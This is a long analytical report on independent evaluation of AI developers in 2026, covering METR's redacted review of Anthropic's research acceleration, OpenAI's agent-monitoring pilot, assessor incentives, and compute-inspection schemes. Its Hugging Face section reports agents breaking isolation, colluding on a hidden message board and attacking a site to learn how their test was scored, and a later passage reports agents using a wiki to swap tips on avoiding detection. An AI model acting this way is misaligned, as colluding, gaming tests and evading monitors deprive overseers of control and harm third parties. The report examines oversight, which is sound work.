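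METR estimated that AI use caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. Developers usually get better models by using more training compute, so a faster build-up of compute could have produced the same curve without any help from AI. METR saw the compute figures and was confident that this had not happened. But better data, more staff and ideas that people had on their own remain possible causes, and METR thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80 per cent figure is an informed guess.

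The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments. In interviews, staff said that AI mostly assists researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

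METR also looked for bottlenecks (shortages of compute, data or new ideas that would slow progress). It saw no significant ones for the next 12 months but was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An assessor with three weeks instead of eleven might in good faith have reported something different.

### What Anthropic redacted

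METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a METR post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

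The public version includes a table of important evidence that separates what METR could discuss from what it could not. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, METR says that this table and explanations elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

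METR could publish the benchmark trend, the finding about training compute, the results of the staff polls and a summary of the kinds of data it had seen. Anthropic removed the detailed description of those data and, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Readers therefore know that METR found nothing likely to slow Anthropic within a year, which is one of the conclusions METR trusts least, but they can't see the reasoning behind it.

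The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Most, but not all, of METR's staff on the project came to believe in a doubling. A trustworthy summary is nearly as good as the original when a document has only one plausible reading, but when there are several, an outside expert needs the original to judge whether METR chose the right one.

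METR acknowledged that its report did not make the evidence transparent and that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Its earlier exercise with four developers, in February and March, was better for readers because METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but the "most informative" evidence is not necessarily the most alarming. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so something they saw at Anthropic changed their minds. This gives the conclusion some extra weight, because they were not looking to confirm what they already believed.

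### The August Risk Report and the factor of two

On 5 November METR also published a review of the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report that covers the dangers of automating AI research. A central question was whether AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as referring to "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

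In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of the work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public version, a private version and other non-public data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". People who had only the public version were therefore likely to underestimate the acceleration. METR's conclusion does not establish that the private version reported more than a doubling, because METR also drew on the other data.

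Whether work is "twice as fast" also depends on the comparison. Suppose Anthropic's earlier pace was 1, including 0.1 from AI, and its present pace is 2. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, it now contributes 0.9, and the pace without it would be 1.1. AI then makes the work about 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which fits Anthropic's public statement. But the pace before any AI assistance was 0.9, and the present pace is more than double that, at 2.2 times.

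These figures are illustrative, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is so wide that both ratios could be below two or both above it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the acceleration report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has promised its own analysis of where it stands.

METR (2026) had written in May that the same section of the previous Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample, framing and coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given METR a non-public supplement that listed the survey questions and described the follow-up with participants. Without the questions, a reader of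 the public report would have found it hard to judge whether they invited a particular answer.

### Would the evidence have helped rivals?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day METR's report appeared. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said it would be wrong to reveal exactly what is driving the acceleration. He argued that the information is commercially sensitive and that revealing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

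The roadmap argument is better than the usual case for trade secrets, because the public would bear part of the harm. If the full report showed that one way of using AI agents to run experiments had saved Anthropic months of work, rivals could copy the method within weeks, and the disclosure could not be undone. Evidence that convincingly explains an acceleration will often also show how to achieve one, so METR could not have avoided the problem simply by wording the report carefully.

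The argument is weaker for estimates of speed than for methods. A figure for how fast Anthropic is moving does not reveal the methods behind that speed, yet the redactions also restricted METR's more detailed estimates. Anthropic could reply that a breakdown by research area would show rivals where to invest. This is a fair objection to a detailed breakdown but a less persuasive one to a rough breakdown.

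Anthropic also let METR publish the conclusion that AI had probably caused most of a doubling in pace, with no bottleneck in sight. That conclusion gives rivals a reason to use more AI in their research. Anthropic evidently accepts some risk of speeding up others when it thinks the public will benefit enough, and it alone decided how much benefit would justify the risk.

McCandlish's two reasons also have different beneficiaries. Commercial secrecy protects Anthropic even when disclosure would make nobody less safe. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and it would have had business reasons to keep its research methods private even if it had no worries about a race. Outsiders cannot tell which redactions prevent a dangerous acceleration and which only protect a lead over competitors.

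The roadmap argument also doesn't justify making METR the only outside reader. A second assessor or a government official bound to secrecy could read all 100 pages without publishing any of them. Each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, so Anthropic would have reason to keep the number small. But with even one more, the public would learn whether another expert also arrived at a factor of two from the same ambiguous evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and suggests a subpoena, a legal order to hand it over.

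### The pilot at OpenAI

The pilot at OpenAI ended on 11 August, the day before METR began its work at Anthropic. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. According to CNA, they described their access as "deep", and it included internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These precautions make it harder for an assessor to take secrets to a rival.

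OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some previous evaluations, they could not disclose the redactions without OpenAI's agreement. The two organisations said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

Keeping the details private is easy to justify in this case, because publishing a weakness in a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to evade the system, possibly including the agents it is meant to watch. That reason matters less once the company has fixed the weakness. It never justified a restriction on disclosing redactions, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that OpenAI removed a paragraph.

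METR also published the summary late, on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. It covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system while the researchers were testing it. OpenAI later told the researchers it had fixed the problems that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. To do so, they would have needed renewed access or new evidence from OpenAI.

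Outsiders have no comparable way to test such a system, because it monitors agents that work inside the company. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise that one METR employee carried out at Anthropic in March. Both exercises gave the developers information they could act on immediately, which seems to have been the main value of the one at OpenAI. The public learned that outsiders had examined the safeguards and found room for improvement, but did not learn enough to judge how good the safeguards are now.

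### The Hugging Face inquiry

After the July attack, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reported that the inquiry grew to six days over three visits. The researchers had noticed gaps in the data and raised them with OpenAI. They received a more complete set of transcripts, which record what the agents wrote and did, only on the last visit.

METR and Redwood's report of 26 August described about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to want mainly to understand how the test they were taking was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see what reached its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning and messages. Without OpenAI's consent, outsiders would have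 known that the attack happened but would have had to guess why.

The late transcripts illustrate the completeness problem. If the researchers had left after two days, they would have based their account on an incomplete record. OpenAI may have had trouble gathering the records of so many agents, and the published account of the delay does not establish that the company withheld anything on purpose. But when the company under examination collects the evidence, assessors find it hard to tell an oversight from concealment. Readers know that the last set of transcripts was more complete than the earlier ones, but they cannot check whether anything was still missing.

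OpenAI also redacted non-public information and commented on the draft, and the researchers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. METR lists the work under "Partnership" on its *Featured Research* page, although the work's title describes it as an "independent investigation".

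METR and Redwood made the unusual admission that they had worried developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their reasoning is understandable, because OpenAI had let them examine an embarrassing failure, and the public might have known less if a harsher report had persuaded every developer to handle the next one privately.

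Readers cannot see this kind of restraint in the text, because an assessor who chooses a milder word or moves a damaging fact further down has no redaction to disclose. The factual findings may be sound, but the researchers changed the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and both affect how serious readers think the failure was. The researchers also had a practical reason to keep the company cooperative during the inquiry, since OpenAI could have ended it after the planned two days, before the fuller transcripts arrived.

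## How the right to refuse becomes bargaining power

An assessor that needs a developer's goodwill for one inquiry usually needs it for the next. Between late September and early November 2026, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a study of the speed of Anthropic's research, and reviews of two sections of the company's risk report, all of which required Anthropic's consent. Both sides therefore negotiate each agreement knowing there will probably be another, and the developer can offer the next one to another assessor. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that assessors know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

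### Why an assessor might soften a finding

Suppose an assessor has found something damaging and can describe it bluntly or mildly. A blunt report raises the assessor's standing with readers and donors by an amount R, but it lowers the chance of another invitation, worth V, by q. The assessor gains from being blunt only if R is greater than q × V. To use invented numbers, if R is 2, V is 10 and q is 30 per cent, the blunt version gains 2 but has an expected loss of 3, so the assessor does better with the mild one. If a second developer offers similar access, V might fall to 5 and the expected loss to 1.5, and the assessor then does better with the blunt version. Some assessors would publish the blunt version even if it left them worse off, but the trade-off exists even if the developer never threatens anyone.

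For an assessor that takes no fee, V is mostly access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

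Disclosure rules handle this incentive poorly. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the assessors' own standard, cannot address the hope of future access and that its check on employment misses pending job offers. In his satirical example, an assessor receives an offer at four times his salary from the company he is examining, and worries that he will lose both the job and the next evaluation if his report is less than glowing.

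### What each side loses if talks fail

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received only four days. It could have refused, but OpenAI could then have released Astra without SecureBio's tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

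A developer that has promised an outside check needs an assessor whom sceptics will believe. How much that assessor can demand depends on who else is available. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of trust by having no assessor, but only 3 by replacing a demanding assessor with an accommodating one. The demanding assessor can then win conditions that burden the developer as much as losing up to 3 units of trust would.

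Anthropic had alternatives to the established non-profits. In mid-September it named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest.

Days later the assessors tried to set a common minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says embedded assessors should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. It also asks each developer to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

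A common minimum gives assessors more bargaining power only if they turn down worse offers. Transluce's head of governance chairs the Forum, yet in November Transluce accepted a ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Transluce may reasonably have judged that limited access was better than none, but every assessor can reason that way, and a developer can count on them to accept worse terms as a result.

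Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, which should make good assessors hard to replace. But even fewer companies build leading models, so an assessor that falls out with one has few others to turn to. Reuters reported that the talks covered a rule barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would help protect trade secrets, but it would also leave the assessor dependent on a single developer while the agreement lasts, which raises V.

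### Who pays and who chooses

Assessors can also depend on AI companies for money, which is a more familiar problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending would be roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. They also want assessors to rotate after a set period, so that assessors and companies don't become too comfortable with each other.

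Some assessors already work without fees because donors fund them, but donors bring their own conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members draw on the same philanthropic network and exchange staff with the industry. The chief executive of Guidelight, one organisation he discusses, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. He also objects that AEF-1 lets an assessor's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

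A shared background is weak evidence that a report is biased, and the field would struggle to function without people who share one. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed safety in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A donor's undisclosed stake is a more serious problem because readers cannot take it into account.

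### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors who depend on the companies they audit took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high potential to pollute have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator for two years. From all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, they randomly chose half in each region for a new system with four changes, which the table compares with the position of AI assessors.

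| Change in Gujarat | AI assessors in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor | The developer chooses the assessor |
| A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work | Some assessors take no fee and rely on donors; others accept payment |
| A technical agency repeated a random sample of readings without warning; each had a 20 per cent chance | No routine equivalent |
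| In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy | No equivalent |

The old system worked badly. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Even the average price plants reported, about 24,000 rupees, was less than the estimated cost of auditing most plants. Some auditors had evidently skipped measurements.

To find the true pollution levels, the researchers had the agency measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the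 new rules applied, so better incentives improved the work of the same people.

The new system also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

A non-profit that takes no fee from the company it examines differs from an auditor under the old Gujarat system in only that one of the table's four respects. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Removing the fee might therefore have achieved little while the plant still chose its auditor. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed common fund would make the first two changes but includes no repeat checks. Their rotation rule also has a discouraging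 precedent, because Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving one plant for more than three years in a row.

Non-profit assessors have stronger reasons to be honest than the Gujarat auditors had. Their influence depends on being believed, and METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration of its research. Assessors seem much more likely to soften their emphasis than to invent results. Softening is also harder to catch, because nobody can return a fortnight later and re-measure a judgement that a risk is low.

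AI developers also have more bargaining power than the plants did. A Gujarat plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so it could shop around for an auditor but could not lawfully go without one. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September 2026, when refusing outside checks had become unusually hard. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed politicians, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a public warning that both his former employers were gambling with people's lives. Staff were also applying pressure. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed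 a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. Developers can replace an assessor who criticises them far more easily than they can replace a large group of their own researchers.

Anthropic also had investors to consider. It had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a US stock listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A planned listing makes another scandal more damaging, which favours admitting outsiders, but it also makes trade secrets more valuable. Even before these events, Amodei wanted another kind of outside pressure, mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for it in June and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

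Amodei promised permanent outside evaluators with the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. He conceded that in the company's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

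These promises gave each company a reason to avoid ending up with no assessor, but they weakened its bargaining position only on points that outsiders could check. Anyone can tell whether a contract gives the company a veto over publication. "Employee-like" access is much vaguer, because employees differ greatly in what they can see.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to engage an outside assessor to check whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but the Accord specifies no method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text mentions a later law only as something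 that "may make sense", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The Accord secured a minimal promise from companies that had made none, and it also gave OpenAI a promise that was easier to keep than Altman's. Mowshowitz noticed that when OpenAI announced its assessments in November, it cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took the reference as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI said only that the assessments supported its commitments under the Accord.

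### Three days in October

The terms under negotiation were less generous than the September announcements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch them work. One of the two sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some assessors appeared to have progressed.

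Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

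Anthropic may have conceded within three days, or Reuters' sources may have been describing separate talks with new assessors and with familiar ones. The terms Anthropic published on 15 October fit both explanations, since they let METR publish freely but kept Anthropic's veto over first-tier assessors. If Anthropic did concede, it did so on the point where Amodei's promise had been most specific and a breach would have been easiest to prove.

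OpenAI then granted narrower access than Anthropic even though the worst incidents were its own, so public pressure alone cannot explain the difference. California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have prompted the assessments, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising the contracts. Litigation may also make a company more cautious about giving assessors access, since a plaintiff could use their findings in court.

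OpenAI also divided the work among four organisations. Mother Jones objected that this let it dictate different terms to each. Using several assessors brings in a wider range of expertise, which the Forum had asked for in its letter. But if one assessor had withdrawn, OpenAI could still have announced the other three.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in the autumn, during the same negotiations. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

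Korbak, the main technical contact for METR during that inquiry, says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

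OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

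A developer needs some control over what its staff tell outsiders. If any employee could share information that an agreement excludes, the limits would have little effect and companies would be more reluctant to let assessors in. But the same control can cut assessors off from informal contact with staff who could tell them what to ask for.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI did not cut off METR, which was among the four organisations it named in November. The scope was narrower than METR had proposed, but no published source links that to the firings.

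### The case for asking permission

Voluntary access can begin quickly. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days after Amodei's pledge, far sooner than most legislatures could pass a bill. Amodei argued that companies should set standards while laws are on the way, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted evaluators who could check training and safeguards in practical detail. NPR reported at about the same time that no law yet required outside evaluations or set how extensive they should be, so an assessor that refused to rely on developers' consent would have seen very little.

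Consent also encourages candour. Engineers can explain a strange result to an invited colleague in a few minutes. But a company that faces a penalty for whatever the visitor finds has reason to send every answer through its lawyers. The dismissed researchers also valued this kind of contact, and in their letter they urged OpenAI to support open dialogue between its own safety researchers and those outside.

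Security is another reason to agree on conditions, for assessors as well as developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do too little to protect the assessor's private material. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass them, which would make the test useless for everyone else. The paper explores encryption and secure hardware as ways to keep the model secret from the assessor and the test secret from the developer. Until such methods are ready, the two sides have to agree on who can be trusted with which material.

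These are good reasons to negotiate how an assessment takes place, but weaker reasons to let the developer choose its assessor or block an unwelcome finding.

### When pressure works without law

The autumn's events suggest that pressure works best on promises that are specific and easy to keep. Letting an assessor say that something is missing is a small concession, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it. Anthropic could lose its lead if its model architecture leaked, and public criticism did not persuade the company to grant access to it.

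Competition helps when a rival has already made a concession. Altman answered Amodei's pledge on the same day, and in November OpenAI's critics drew their clearest argument from the comparison with Anthropic's terms. The effect was weaker on Google, Meta and xAI, which had promised less and could simply point to the Accord.

Pressure also has to last until the next negotiation. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI runs for four months, and the news may be about something else by the time it ends. A credible threat of legislation would maintain pressure between incidents, but the Accord signalled that the federal government planned no regulation for now. Kokotajlo concludes that only legal mandates will change the balance of power.

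Developers can also influence how much pressure they face, because much of it starts with bad news that they learn first. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, but it had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on avoiding detection. Nolan reports that the public learned of the wiki episode only because outside researchers found it.

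## Compute inspections step by step, and what each step needs from the operator

Governments that base rules on training compute have so far relied on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the United States or the UK. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking large training runs by sampling. AI chips would save occasional traces of their work, and inspectors would examine a random selection of the chips.

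Baker and colleagues have since described six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle support an inspection if the others failed. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three layers depend on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's cooperation, and a whistleblower programme can run in a weaker form without it. For the other four layers, the operator has to open, install or hand over something.

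### Declaring sites and chips

The operator first hands over a list of its data centres and the AI chips in each, with serial numbers and owners. It updates the list whenever it buys, sells or moves chips. Baker and colleagues consider this list much less sensitive than records of what the chips do, because it contains no model weights or algorithms. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

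The operator also has to declare what it used the chips for. Cloud companies already hold much of this information because they bill customers for their usage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that each provider calculate its customers' totals with the same hardware estimate that an assessor can use to check a single training run. A customer could rent from several providers to stay under a limit, so the providers would have to share their records. Any provider that refused would leave a gap in the total. If a company runs its own chips, there are no cloud bills, so inspectors depend on the company's logs.

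The rules must also set how many chips an owner can keep without declaring them. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of chips over several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any cluster outside monitored sites that is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A low limit makes it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters, but it would also require consent from many universities and small firms that pose little danger.

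If an operator declines to declare anything, inspectors can still count the chips they find. But they cannot tell whether any are missing, and they have no list from which to draw a random sample.

### Counting the chips

In Shavit's procedure, the inspectors name a random sample of serial numbers and the operator produces those chips. The inspectors check that the numbers match, read any log stored on the chip and look for signs of physical tampering. A match shows that the operator still has the chip and has not secretly resold it.

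The operator has to open its server rooms, take machines out of service and let outsiders handle expensive hardware. Instead of letting inspectors in, it could send the selected servers, without their storage drives, to a neutral site, which Shavit thinks security-conscious owners might prefer. Inspectors could examine the chips just as closely there, but they would not see what else was in the server rooms.

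If the operator refuses both, inspectors have to rely on the operator's own count of its chips. The seller's records might confirm how many it bought, but not how many it still has or where they are.

### Watching for removal

A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. An operator with two sites could show inspectors the same chips at both if the visits were a week apart. Seals show whether anyone has opened the servers, and cameras show whether anyone has added or removed chips. Inspectors can also monitor the exits jointly with the operator's guards, which has a precedent in nuclear arms control.

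Most data centres already have fences and cameras, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own cameras rather than rely on the operator's. They suggest pointing the cameras at the chips, which also limits what else the inspectors see. The operator has to leave this equipment alone and account for every broken seal. Even honest operators will break some seals when technicians replace failed hardware, so inspectors need to attend repairs or examine the discarded parts.

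Without seals or cameras, the inspectors have to return more often or accept that the chips may have been elsewhere between visits.

Remote location checks could replace some visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The operator has to keep the chips connected to the internet. If it extracts a chip's key, a different device can answer in the chip's place. Nvidia already has a tool that checks the identity and location of more than 100,000 chips, and it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia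 GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Checking what the chips computed

Training a forbidden model can use the same chips and the same basic arithmetic as answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, inspectors need the operator's records, measurements from inside the data centre, or both.

In the first step of Shavit's method, software on the chip briefly freezes it at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The operator keeps this snapshot, and the inspector receives only a hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot. If anyone alters the snapshot, it no longer matches the hash. The moments have to be random because the operator could otherwise swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot.

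The developer also keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a second transcript that leads to exactly the same weights. An inspector can therefore test whether the declared training would have produced the snapshot. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector repeats randomly chosen parts. Large training runs are not exactly reproducible, so the inspector has to allow some margin of error even if the developer is honest.

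Inspectors only have to catch one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many chips, s, they have to examine in each inspection period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fm)))] × m/t

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, m is the length of the inspection period in days and t is the length of the run in days. The term 1 − e^(−fm) is the chance that a chip used throughout the period saved at least one snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, this chance is 95 per cent.

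Shavit finds that, for an operator with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would have to examine roughly 24,300, because a smaller run uses fewer chips and is easier to miss. The 90 per cent chance applies only when a run reaches twice the legal limit, since a snapshot from before the run passes the limit shows no violation.

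Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ operations, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate may already be too low, because more chips require more inspections. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to a study that Baker and colleagues cite.

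The operator has to run the snapshot software and let inspectors examine the chips, and the developer has to supply the transcripts. Shavit would exempt some chips, because nobody can yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips the owner allows inspectors to monitor.

Repeating parts of a training run requires the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a small separate cluster that both sides can secure. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the developer's side would control the surrounding building and everything that leaves it, which might be only a yes-or-no answer.

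The two sides also have to agree on who or what runs the tests in the cluster. A fixed program reveals the least, but its programmers have to foresee every way of cheating. A human inspector can investigate a strange result but will remember what they saw. An AI auditor might be able to investigate strange results too and then have its memory wiped, but Baker and colleagues do not know when such systems will be reliable enough.

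If the developer withholds the code, inspectors cannot tell whether a log is true. Even with the code, they might accept a fake log, because a dishonest developer may be able to construct a convincing record of computations it never ran. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

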